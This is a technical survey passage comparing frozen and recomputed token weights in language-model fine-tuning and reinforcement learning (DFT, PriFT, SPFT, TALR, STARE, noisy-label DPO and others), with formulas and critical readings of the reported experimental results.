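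They also sorted the tokens into five equal groups by initial probability. The median probability moved close to 1 in the groups that started high and towards zero in the lowest groups. SFT produced a weaker version of the same pattern. DFT barely raises the probability of improbable tokens, so they become even less probable whenever training raises the probability of competing tokens in similar contexts.

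### The target of frozen weights

Frozen weights have a target that one can write down. For a given context, let $d(v)$ be the share of the data in which token $v$ comes next, and $p_0(v)$ its probability under the frozen model. The loss is

$$-\sum_v d(v)\,p_0(v)\,\log p(v) = Z\,\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, p) + H(p^*)\big], \qquad p^*(v) = \frac{d(v)\,p_0(v)}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the sum of $d(v)\,p_0(v)$ over all tokens and $H$ is entropy. Only the KL divergence depends on the model being trained, and it is zero when $p = p^*$. Hu and colleagues use this argument to prove that frozen weights fit the product of the data distribution and the prior, their name for the frozen model's distribution. DFT's first complete round of reweighting would end at the same place, but DFT goes on to further rounds.

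The next table shows where each method would settle, given unlimited training and two possible tokens.

| Token's share of the data | Initial probability | SFT | Frozen weights | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 69% | 100% |
| 60% | 10% | 60% | 14% | 100% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90% | 0.9% | 100% |

Frozen weights also sharpen the distribution somewhat. In the second row, the initial model already matches the data, so the product counts the same preference twice, as WPO's weights do for preference pairs.

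The last row shows a drawback of a fixed target. Suppose the token represents a fact that is new to the model. Even if nine out of ten demonstrations contain the token, frozen weights keep its probability below 1% however long training lasts. DFT would learn the fact eventually, because its weight rises with the token's probability.

When every demonstration continues a context with the same token, the target gives that token a probability of 100% regardless of the prior, so frozen weights only slow the learning. If training adjusts only the token's log-odds, in very small steps, then compared with SFT, DFT takes about 19 times as long to raise the token's probability from 1% to 50%, and frozen weights take 100 times as long.

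How much this matters depends on the task. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found that before fine-tuning, models gave demonstrated tokens an average probability of about 0.8 in mathematics, 0.5 in medical reasoning and 0.01 on puzzles with words drawn as patterns of characters. An objective equivalent to DFT clearly beat SFT in mathematics, made no consistent difference in medicine and lost to SFT on the puzzles. That objective used recomputed weights. Frozen weights would probably do no better on such puzzles, because they would stay near 0.01 even after the model had begun to learn. Wang and colleagues leave tasks with weak priors to future work.

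### More varied answers in mathematics

In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues trained on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions for one epoch. They then sampled 16 answers per problem on five benchmarks and recorded Avg@16 and Pass@16. PriFT-prob is the version that uses DFT's rule.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Avg@16 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Pass@16 | Qwen3-8B-Base, Avg@16 | Qwen3-8B-Base, Pass@16 |
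|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0% | 64.1% | 29.9% | 66.4% |
| SFT | 23.5% | 55.5% | 23.2% | 55.0% |
| DFT | 35.9% | 53.9% | 36.4% | 57.4% |
| Anchored SFT | 35.9% | 60.9% | 35.0% | 62.3% |
| PriFT-prob | 39.7% | 68.6% | 36.7% | 63.8% |

Freezing the weights raised Pass@16 by 14.76 percentage points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 6.36 points on Qwen3-8B. Mean accuracy rose less, by only 0.3 points on Qwen3-8B. Every method in the table left Qwen3-8B's Pass@16 below its level before training, so PriFT mostly limited the loss on that model.

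The result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is solid. Over three random seeds, Pass@16 averaged 68.5% with PriFT-prob and 55.0% with DFT, with standard deviations of about 1 point. DFT's small weights also shrink its updates, which could have affected the comparison, but the gap remained when Wang and colleagues rescaled the weights in every response to average 1.

DFT had the higher mean accuracy in some of the other tests. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, which scored only 2.0% before training, DFT reached 18.5% and PriFT-prob 15.9%. One would expect frozen weights to do worse when the initial model is weak. PriFT-prob still had the higher Pass@16 with this model.

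Hu and colleagues included PriFT in their comparison of SFT and DFT. PriFT beat DFT on Pass@8 with all four models, by 4.6 to 10.0 points, and on mean accuracy with three of them. A second group thus found the same pattern under different sampling settings, which is good evidence that freezing this rule preserves variety.

### Reinforcement learning afterwards

Developers often follow SFT with reinforcement learning, which compares several answers to the same problem. If all the answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the comparison, so a model with less varied answers has less to gain. Wang and colleagues tested this by running 100 steps of DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on their fine-tuned models. The table shows Avg@16 before and after.

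| Starting point | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, before | After | Qwen3-8B-Base, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 17.8% | 32.2% | 23.2% | 42.7% |
| DFT | 31.4% | 35.2% | 36.4% | 39.6% |
| PriFT-prob | 31.4% | 38.6% | 36.7% | 46.2% |

DFT and PriFT-prob started at almost the same level, but PriFT-prob gained two to three times as much as DFT. SFT gained the most and overtook DFT on Qwen3-8B, where its Pass@16 of 70.2% equalled PriFT-prob's. Wang and colleagues stopped at 100 steps to save computing time, so longer runs might have closed more of the gap between SFT and PriFT.

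### Fixed weights from a different model

PriFT's token weights are fixed, and they also come from the initial model. To test whether any fixed weights would work, Wang and colleagues trained reference models with DFT on different numbers of medical examples and froze them. They then used each reference model to compute the token weights for training a fresh copy of the initial model on 10,000 other examples.

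Using the initial model as the reference, without further training, gave the best results. A reference trained on as few as 2,000 examples gave substantially worse results, and with more training the results fell below those from DFT's recomputed weights. References trained with ordinary SFT reduced performance less.

The product target may explain this. Take the 60/40 example with an initial probability of 50%. If DFT has already moved the reference to 88%, frozen weights from that reference give a target of 92% instead of 60%. That target is fixed, but it is sharpened from the first step. Recomputed weights also sharpen, but they start from the initial model and do so gradually.

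A moving average of the model's parameters offers a compromise between the two methods:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} \leftarrow \rho\,\theta_{\text{avg}} + (1-\rho)\,\theta.$$

Computing the weights from $\theta_{\text{avg}}$ gives DFT when $\rho = 0$ and PriFT when $\rho = 1$. Pass@16 generally rose with $\rho$, but no moving average beat using the initial model to compute the weights. Smoothing short-term changes in the weights therefore accounts for only part of PriFT's advantage.

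A stronger reference model didn't reliably help either. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached a Pass@16 of 59.9% with token weights computed from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 63.7% with token weights from its own initial version. However, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B improved from 46.1% to 47.3% with token weights from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The initial model is a good default, but a reference with more knowledge of the task can sometimes work better.

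### Ranking tokens instead of using their probability

Raw probability favours easy tokens. A comma that the initial model predicts with 95% confidence gets more than three times the weight of a medical term that is its first choice at 30%. PriFT-mass, the paper's second method, instead scores a demonstrated token $y$ by the total probability of all tokens that the initial model considers no more likely than $y$:

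$$u(y) = \sum_{v:\,p_0(v) \le p_0(y)} p_0(v).$$

The trainer gives full weight to tokens that score at least 0.5 and drops the rest. For example, five tokens with probabilities of 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% score 1, 0.70, 0.45, 0.25 and 0.10, so the trainer keeps the first two. The most probable token always scores 1, even when its probability is low.

PriFT-mass achieved an Avg@16 of 40.7% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 39.2% with Qwen3-8B, beating PriFT-prob on both models. A simple cut-off can also work well in mathematics, even with recomputed probabilities. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, ordinary SFT that skipped tokens with probabilities below 20% scored 38.2% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, versus 36.5% for the DFT-like objective and 22.7% for SFT on every token.

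On medical questions, with 100,000 training examples, PriFT-mass averaged 42.0%, PriFT-prob 38.1% and DFT 31.6%. Anchored SFT did about as well as PriFT-mass, at 42.4%. DFT's score is uncertain because the anchored SFT paper reports 38.1% for DFT in a very similar experiment, which would match PriFT-prob.

The ranking helps when the initial model is unsure, but not when it is confidently wrong. If the model gives a new fact a probability of 0.1% and one alternative the rest, the fact's score is 0.001. PriFT-mass drops the fact, while PriFT-prob would give it a tiny weight.

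### Showing the frozen model the answer

Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning (SPFT), the method that Hu and colleagues propose, keeps the weights frozen but tries to improve the prior. The frozen model sees the problem's correct final answer, $c$, before it assigns probabilities to the demonstration. The model in training doesn't see it. By Bayes' rule, the weight of token $y_t$ is

$$p_0(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t}) = p_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \times \frac{p_0(c \mid x, y_{\le t})}{p_0(c \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

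If writing a token raises the chance of reaching the correct answer from 20% to 40%, its weight doubles. An unfamiliar but useful step can therefore gain weight, which PriFT-prob doesn't allow. The rule is exact only if all these probabilities come from one consistent joint distribution. A language model with the answer in its prompt may not meet this condition, so the formula is better read as motivation for the method.

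Hu and colleagues also tested a version of SPFT that recomputed the weights from the current model, which was still given the answer. With their results for DFT and PriFT on the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, this covers all four combinations of frozen or current weights, with or without the answer.

| Weights | Avg@8 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputed, without the answer (DFT) | 29.64% | 46.43% |
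| Frozen, without the answer (PriFT) | 27.78% | 54.81% |
| Recomputed, with the answer | 29.82% | 54.89% |
| Frozen, with the answer (SPFT) | 32.94% | 55.65% |

With the answer in view, computing the weights from a frozen model raised mean accuracy by 3.1 points but Pass@8 by less than a point. Recomputing the weights kept nearly as much variety in the model's answers, so it doesn't always narrow them as much as it does in DFT.

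The averages also hide a large reversal on Minerva, a set of 272 science and mathematics problems. The recomputed version reached a Pass@8 of 51.10% and the frozen one 40.44%, a difference of 29 problems. Hu and colleagues don't explain this, and it could be partly chance because each version was run only once. Still, the difference is too large to ignore in an experiment meant to show that the reference should stay frozen.

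SPFT had higher mean accuracy than PriFT with three of the four models in the mathematics tests. With the fourth, Qwen3-8B, PriFT scored 48.6% and SPFT scored 47.8%.

For programming, the frozen model gets a short description of the algorithm, such as "dynamic programming". This averaged 59.7% on four tests, compared with 57.7% when the frozen model saw the complete reference program. Hu and colleagues suggest that the complete program makes the model confident about routine code too, which dilutes the weight on the important choices.

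### A recomputed rule that wins on code

The same programming tests include a case in which a recomputed rule beat PriFT. The rule is Token-Adaptive Loss Reweighting (TALR), from Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the practical form of its weight as

$$w = \max\big(p^{1/\tau},\; 0.01\big),$$

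where $p$ is the token's current probability and $\tau$ is the median, over the responses in the batch, of the average loss per token. At $\tau = 1$, this is DFT with a floor. At $\tau = 0.5$, the exponent is 2, and a token with a probability of 10% has a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.1. TALR therefore becomes stricter as the loss falls, but a token that training makes more probable can still gain weight.

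Lin and colleagues designed TALR to protect a model's general abilities. In their theory, large updates on improbable tokens account for most of the possible damage. They observed that some difficult tokens became easier during training and then gained weight, so training gradually shifted from easy tokens to harder ones. Weights computed from a frozen model can't adjust this way. After training on a task that involves calculating medical scores from patient notes, TALR averaged 71.7% on general tests, compared with 69.2% for SFT, but scored 3.3 points lower on the task itself.

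With Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, Hu and colleagues report these averages over the four programming tests:

| Method | Weights | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 52.08% |
| SFT | Equal | 49.03% |
| Anchored SFT | Recomputed | 53.92% |
| PriFT | Frozen | 57.95% |
| TALR | Recomputed | 59.00% |
| SPFT | Frozen | 59.70% |

TALR's small lead over PriFT came entirely from the two versions of HumanEval, a set of 164 problems. TALR solved six more problems on one version and three more on the other. The rules also differ in their exponent and floor, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recomputing the weights.

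Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of recomputing TALR's weights in mathematics by computing them from the initial model instead. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, this change raised Pass@16 from 57.4% to 62.0% but lowered mean accuracy from 32.0% to 30.7%. Recomputed weights would therefore suit a developer who samples one answer per problem, and frozen weights one who can check many answers.

### What a nonnegative weight can't do

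All these methods decide how strongly to push a demonstrated token up. None can push it down, as Li and colleagues show in their 2026 paper on token reweighting. For a weight $w$ under stop-gradient, the direct change in the model's raw scores is proportional to

$$w\,(e_y - \pi),$$

where $\pi$ lists the current probabilities of all tokens, and $e_y$ has a 1 for the demonstrated token and 0 for every other. If three tokens have probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30% and the demonstration contains the first, the change is $w$ times (0.8, −0.5, −0.3). A weight of zero or more can shrink or enlarge this step but can't reverse it, and it makes no difference whether the weight is frozen or recomputed. If the demonstrated token is a mistake, the best such a weight can do is ignore it.

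This limit covers only a token's direct effect on its own scores. Tokens share the model's parameters, so training on one can still lower another. The result also doesn't apply to methods with negative weights or extra loss terms, such as the KL penalty in anchored SFT.

Li and colleagues respond by correcting the model after training. Their method, SCALE, first runs ordinary SFT on an adapter, a small set of matrices added to the frozen initial model. It then freezes the adapter too and learns a multiplier $\lambda$ for the adapter's contribution in each part of the network at each token. A value of 0 switches the contribution off, a negative value reverses it and a value above 1 amplifies it. SCALE learns the multipliers by minimizing the entropy of the model's predictions, assuming that helpful contributions make the model more certain. The paper's analysis shows that this can backfire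 where the model favours a wrong answer.

In mathematics, SCALE averaged 37.8% with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 43.6% with the 7B version, compared with 32.8% and 37.5% for DFT. SCALE's scores are inflated because Li and colleagues tried 42 ranges for $\lambda$ and reported the one that scored best on the test benchmarks. Minimizing entropy also makes predictions sharper, so SCALE could lose variety as DFT does, but the scores wouldn't show this because they are means over 16 answers.

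Reversal contributed to the mathematics scores. When Li and colleagues set all negative multipliers to zero in the trained models, accuracy fell from 37.1% to 20.1% for the 1.5B model and from 42.5% to 33.4% for the 7B model. On code, the same change raised one model's accuracy from 49.8% to 52.6%.

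## Recomputed weights based on learning progress, entropy or a separate objective

DFT gives a token more weight as the model learns it, and freezing the weights stops this feedback loop. Recomputed weights can also provide negative feedback, weakening an adjustment once it has had its effect. Several methods from 2026 rely on this, although their papers rarely compare recomputed weights with weights computed once.

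### Less weight for problems the model can solve

Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, weight each demonstration by how often the model fails the same problem. Before an update, the model answers the problem a few times and a program checks the final answers. If a share $\hat p$ is correct, the demonstration gets the weight

$$w = 1 - \hat p.$$

The model still trains only on the demonstration, and its own answers do nothing except set the weight.

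The formula comes from reinforcement learning. Let the reward be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average squared advantage is smallest when the baseline is the success rate $p$. Correct answers then have an advantage of $1-p$ and wrong ones $-p$, so the policy gradient is

$$p\,(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y) \mid \text{correct}] - (1-p)\,p\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y) \mid \text{wrong}].$$

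At a success rate of 1%, the factor $p(1-p)$ is about 0.01, and the model learns almost nothing. Wen and colleagues replace the rare correct samples with the demonstration, which is always available. This changes the frequency of correct samples from $p$ to 1 and drops the wrong answers, leaving a weight of $1-p$. They acknowledge that the substitution isn't an algebraic identity, so the derivation motivates the weight but doesn't prove it optimal.

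When the success rate rises from 20% to 80%, the weight falls from 0.8 to 0.2, whereas DFT raises a token's weight from 0.2 to 0.8 as the token's probability rises over the same range. A success rate over whole answers is not a token probability, but the two are equal for one-token answers, so the methods can be compared directly in that case. The table shows where each method would settle if the demonstrations for one type of question gave two different answers and the program checked the model against each demonstration's own answer.

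| Share of demonstrations with the more common answer | SFT | Weight $1-p$ | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 55% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 75% | 100% |

In the second row, the pushes balance when $0.9(1-p)^2 = 0.1p^2$, which puts the probability of the more common answer at 75%. If the less common answer is a labelling error, the falling weight makes that error two and a half times as likely as it is under SFT. A model that correctly answers a mislabelled problem fails the check, so the mislabelled demonstration keeps a high weight while the weights on correct ones fall.

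In image experiments with wrong labels, dynamic importance weighting lowered the weight of examples with high loss, on the assumption that their labels were bad. Wen and colleagues instead raise the weight of examples on which the model fails, because they take failure as a sign of unfinished learning. Failure alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Wen and colleagues assume a reliable checker and good demonstrations, and didn't test their method with wrong labels.

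With two sampled answers per problem, the weight can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. If the model solves every problem 80% of the time, all the weights should be 0.2, but the estimates will be 0 for 64% of problems, 0.5 for 32% and 1 for 4%. These estimates are correct on average, but their variation cuts the effective sample size to a third of the batch.

The experiments used 10,000 multiple-choice mathematics questions with solutions from a much larger model. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

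| Model | MATH-500, before | SFT | Weighted | GPQA, before | SFT | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 22.0% | 24.2% | 24.2% | 14.1% | 15.7% | 20.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 56.4% | 52.2% | 57.4% | 25.8% | 17.2% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.6% | 76.4% | 79.0% | 10.1% | 27.3% | 32.3% |

With the 1.7B model, most of the gain over SFT came from avoiding the drop in performance that SFT caused. The GPQA scores are hard to interpret. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so scores well below that suggest the models often failed to give a usable answer. On MATH-500, GRPO did much better with the smallest model (36.2%) and worse with the largest (71.4%).

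Wen and colleagues also trained the 0.6B model with random weights that had the same average as the success-rate weights. It scored 21.4% on MATH-500 and 15.2% on GPQA, compared with 24.0% and 20.7% with the success-rate weights, so smaller updates alone don't explain the result. When they gave full weight to every problem except those the model solved in all four attempts, it scored 23.8% on MATH-500, one problem fewer than with the success-rate weights, and 15.2% on GPQA.

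They didn't test weights computed from the initial model. Each run lasted one epoch, so each demonstration was used once and needed only one weight. Computing all the weights before training would have taken the same number of samples, and comparing the two sets of weights would have shown whether the model's progress during the epoch mattered.

Their convergence proof limits how often the weights can be recomputed. It requires the number of training steps to be at most the square of the number of steps between weight updates. For the proof to cover a run of 10,000 steps, the weights would have to stay fixed for at least 100 steps at a time.

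### Token weights that respond to entropy

In long reinforcement learning runs, a policy's entropy often falls almost to zero. Its answers to a problem become alike, which leaves GRPO little to learn from. *STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) traces this collapse to individual tokens.

Suppose the next token is X with probability 90% and Y with probability 10%. For the same reward and step size, rewarding X raises X's log-odds by 0.2 units, and rewarding Y lowers X's log-odds by 1.8. X comes up nine times as often, so if both tokens earn the same reward on average, the effects cancel exactly. Entropy falls when more likely tokens tend to appear in better-rewarded responses. Luo and colleagues prove the cancellation for any distribution and conclude that a small change in the weights should be enough to reverse the fall in entropy.

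STARE computes the policy's mean entropy in every batch. If it is below a target of 0.3 nats, STARE multiplies the weight by 1.1 for the least probable 10% of tokens in responses with positive advantages. Above the target, every weight is 1. A two-sided version also multiplies the weight by 0.9 for the least probable 10% of tokens in responses with negative advantages, because making unlikely tokens even less probable also lowers entropy.

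The paper reports that fixed weights are enough in most settings, but only the size of the multiplier is fixed. The table shows accuracy on two mathematics competitions after 1,000 steps with Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.2% | 17.3% |
| Multiplier of 1.1, always on | 36.7% | 18.9% |
| Multiplier of 1.1, on only at low entropy | 38.0% | 20.0% |
| Multiplier that adjusts itself, best setting | 37.7% | 19.5% |

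Adjusting the multiplier brought no benefit. The choice of tokens and the on/off switch still depend on the current policy. Leaving the multiplier on all the time lowered the score on each test by about a point because entropy rose too far. GRPO also generates new responses for every batch, so a developer has no stored tokens with weights to freeze.

Another test replaced the ranking with a fixed rule that selected every token with a probability below 10%. After 4,000 steps, this rule reached 38.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 44.2% for STARE and 37.1% for GRPO. Fewer tokens fall below a fixed cut-off as a policy becomes more confident, while the ranking always selects the same share.

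STARE's advantage over GRPO grew in long runs. GRPO's entropy approached zero within 1,000 steps and its accuracy stopped improving, while STARE kept entropy near the target and kept improving up to step 5,000. Over six mathematics benchmarks, STARE averaged 54.4% and GRPO 49.1%. Luo and colleagues compared target entropies on the same competitions they report as results, so tuning may account for some of the lead. Even the worst target they tried, 0.1 nats, reached 40.4% on AIME 2024.

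### Preference weights learned from a consistency test

Wrong labels in preference data call for a different correction. Suppose 90% of people prefer response A to response B, but random errors flip 20% of the labels. A then wins only 74% of the recorded comparisons, and DPO fits a margin of 1.05 instead of 2.20. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, show how weights that depend on the label can correct this. If $q$ is the recorded share of wins for A, and $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the weights of pairs labelled in favour of A and B, the best margin is

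$$m^* = \log\frac{q}{1-q} + \log\frac{g_A}{g_B}.$$

In the example, pairs labelled in favour of A need 3.2 times the weight of the others. A developer doesn't know the true preference or the error rate, so Qu and colleagues train a small network to choose the weights:

1. The network computes each pair's weight from the two responses' DPO scores under the current policy.
2. The software makes a trial update of the policy with these weights.
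3. The trial policy judges a second set of pairs twice, once with the original prompt and once after translating the prompt into Chinese and back. The software keeps only the pairs on which the first judgement is at least 60% confident.
4. The software adjusts the weight network so that the trial update would bring the second judgement closer to the first, then makes the real update with the new weights.

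This outer objective needs no clean labels, but it can't detect an error that the policy makes consistently, because the policy's own confident judgement serves as the correct answer.

Qu and colleagues compared the learned weights with the formula $\sigma(m)$, which they call fixed, although its value changes whenever the policy does. DPO's gradient already contains the factor $\sigma(-m)$, so the weighted gradient for a pair is proportional to $\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)$. This product is 0.25 at a margin of zero and 0.10 at 2 or −2. The formula therefore gives little influence to pairs the policy has learned and to pairs whose label the policy strongly contradicts. Wen and colleagues' rule would give the contradicted pairs full influence.

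The table shows how often GPT-5.1 preferred each method's response over ordinary DPO's on 800 prompts. The policy was Llama-2-7B, and the tasks were TL;DR summaries and single-turn dialogue. Ties don't count as wins, so a win rate below 50% can still mean more wins than losses. The method in the last column uses a small set of correctly labelled pairs instead of the consistency test.

| Task and share of flipped labels | Formula $\sigma(m)$ | Learned, consistency test | Learned, clean labels |
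|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 20% | 55.0% | 61.6% | 52.8% |
| TL;DR, 30% | 61.5% | 61.1% | 61.9% |
| TL;DR, 40% | 49.4% | 61.1% | 62.6% |
| Dialogue, 20% | 62.6% | 65.1% | 58.9% |
| Dialogue, 30% | 63.9% | 74.0% | 73.4% |
| Dialogue, 40% | 37.5% | 40.6% | 39.0% |

Learning the weights clearly helped in two of the six settings, summaries with 40% noise and dialogue with 30%. The lead on summaries with 20% noise depends on the 60% confidence threshold in step 3. The win rate was 54.6% with a 55% threshold and 50.9% with a 70% threshold.

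Every pair starts with a margin of zero, so both rules give all pairs the same weight at first. Freezing the weights at that point would amount to ordinary DPO. In every setting, both rules won more comparisons against DPO than they lost, which is evidence that recomputing helped. Nobody tested computing the weights once, partway through training, and then freezing them.

The network learned to recognize many of the flipped labels. On summaries with 20% noise, its average weight was 0.72 for correct pairs and 0.33 for flipped ones. On dialogue with 40% noise, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, yet the method still won 41% of comparisons with DPO and lost 17%. Some of its advantage on dialogue probably came from something other than detecting flipped labels.

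### Agreement with the rest of the batch

Tan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Important Example Mining for Reinforcement Finetuning*, recompute weights for every small batch from the examples' gradients. An example's importance is

$$I_i = \eta\,\langle g_i, G\rangle,$$

where $g_i$ is its gradient, $G$ is the sum of all the gradients in the batch and $\eta$ is the learning rate. To first order, this is how much the batch's expected reward would drop if the update left the example out. The method then looks for the weights that maximize $\sum_i w_i I_i$, on condition that the weighted gradient is as long as the original one. The condition stops the weights from changing the size of the update. Finally, the software sets any negative weights to zero.

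The exact solution to this problem gives every example the same weight. The sum to maximize is $\eta$ times the inner product of $G$ and the weighted gradient. Among vectors of the permitted length, $G$ itself has the largest inner product with $G$, because it points the same way. For instance, two examples with gradients (1, 0) and (0, 2) have importances in the ratio 1 to 4, but raising the second weight also uses up four times as much of the permitted length, so the best weights are 1 and 1.

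The paper's closed-form solution also gives equal weights, with a scale factor that appears to be the reciprocal of the correct one. Yet Tan and colleagues report unequal weights that change during training, so their software must depart from these equations. Approximate gradients, or a small term to stabilize the matrix inversion, would be enough to make the weights unequal.

The implementation still improved average benchmark scores. For four language models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 1.7 to 3.4 percentage points higher than with GRPO, although accuracy on one benchmark, AMC-23, fell for two of the models. For two vision-language models, the average over six benchmarks rose from 59.1% to 61.8% and from 64.9% to 67.3%.

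Two of the baselines, LIMR and HVS, select training examples once before the main run, which is equivalent to giving each example a fixed weight of 0 or 1. They averaged 58.3% and 59.5% with the smaller vision-language model, and 64.9% and 63.9% with the larger. They also measure importance differently, so their lower scores don't isolate the effect of recomputing. Freezing the gradient scores from an early batch would have been a closer test.

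On MathVerse, a visual mathematics benchmark, the larger model scored 52.7% with ordinary training, 53.0% when random values replaced the importance scores, and 58.0% with the full method. Random weights made almost no difference here, unlike in the image experiments with wrong labels. Training with the full method took 71.2 hours, compared with 70.3 without reweighting and 122 for each of the two methods that select examples in advance.

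During training, the weights of easy problems fell quickly and those of hard problems tended to rise, much as in the success-rate method. But the score measures only how well an example agrees with the current batch. An example that teaches a rare skill may score low because it agrees with few others. The score would also treat a mistake as important if most of the batch shared it.

### Reweighting when the model writes its own training data

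All the methods so far have some outside check on the training signal, such as demonstrations, preference labels or a program that marks answers. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (Luo, Li and Ghanem, 2026) studies models that train on their own unchecked text. In test-time training, a model continues to update some of its parameters while in use, so that it can retain information from text that no longer fits in its input. If the model generated that text, each update also changes the text it will learn from next.

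Each model received about 8,000 tokens of a real book, then generated the rest of a 128,000-token stream, updating after every 1,024 tokens. Its loss on human-written passages was measured at intervals. Compared with discarding the updates on generated text, keeping them raised this loss by 3.01 nats per token for a model with 125 million parameters, 6.00 for one with 760 million and 0.40 for one with 3 billion.

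When a frozen copy of the model generated the text instead, more than 98% of the damage disappeared at the two smaller sizes. The learner still trained on generated text after every chunk, and it moved further from its initial parameters than in the closed loop. The damage therefore came mostly from the feedback between the learner's updates and its later training text.

Giving less weight to repeated text reduced the damage but left 54% of it. Repetition is a result of the loop, and a weight based on it doesn't measure whether an update will help with other text. In the closed loop, an average update lowered the loss on the chunk it came from by 0.035 nats and raised the loss on the next real passage by 0.038 nats. Any weight that increases with fit to the model's own text would give more weight to such updates.

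Resetting the adapted parameters every eight chunks removed 94% of the damage, but in a separate test on real text, it kept only 44% of the benefit of learning. Replacing 33 of the 105 generated chunks with real passages left about 6% of the damage when the passages were evenly spaced, and about 60% when the same passages came in bursts.

Luo and colleagues then tested each update on independent real text and kept it only if the loss there didn't rise, which amounts to giving each update a weight of 0 or 1. With this test, the gaps at the two smaller sizes were 0.07 and −0.02 nats, neither clearly different from zero. Only 22 of 936 and 18 of 312 updates on generated text passed, compared with 89 of 113 when the stream was real text.

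They also tried the approach on an agent that shops on a simulated website and trains on its own actions, using the reward on separate validation tasks to decide which updates to keep. The agent completed 10.5% of its tasks when it kept every update, 16.0% when it kept none, and 18.5% when it used the validation reward to choose, which kept 10 of 180 blocks of updates.
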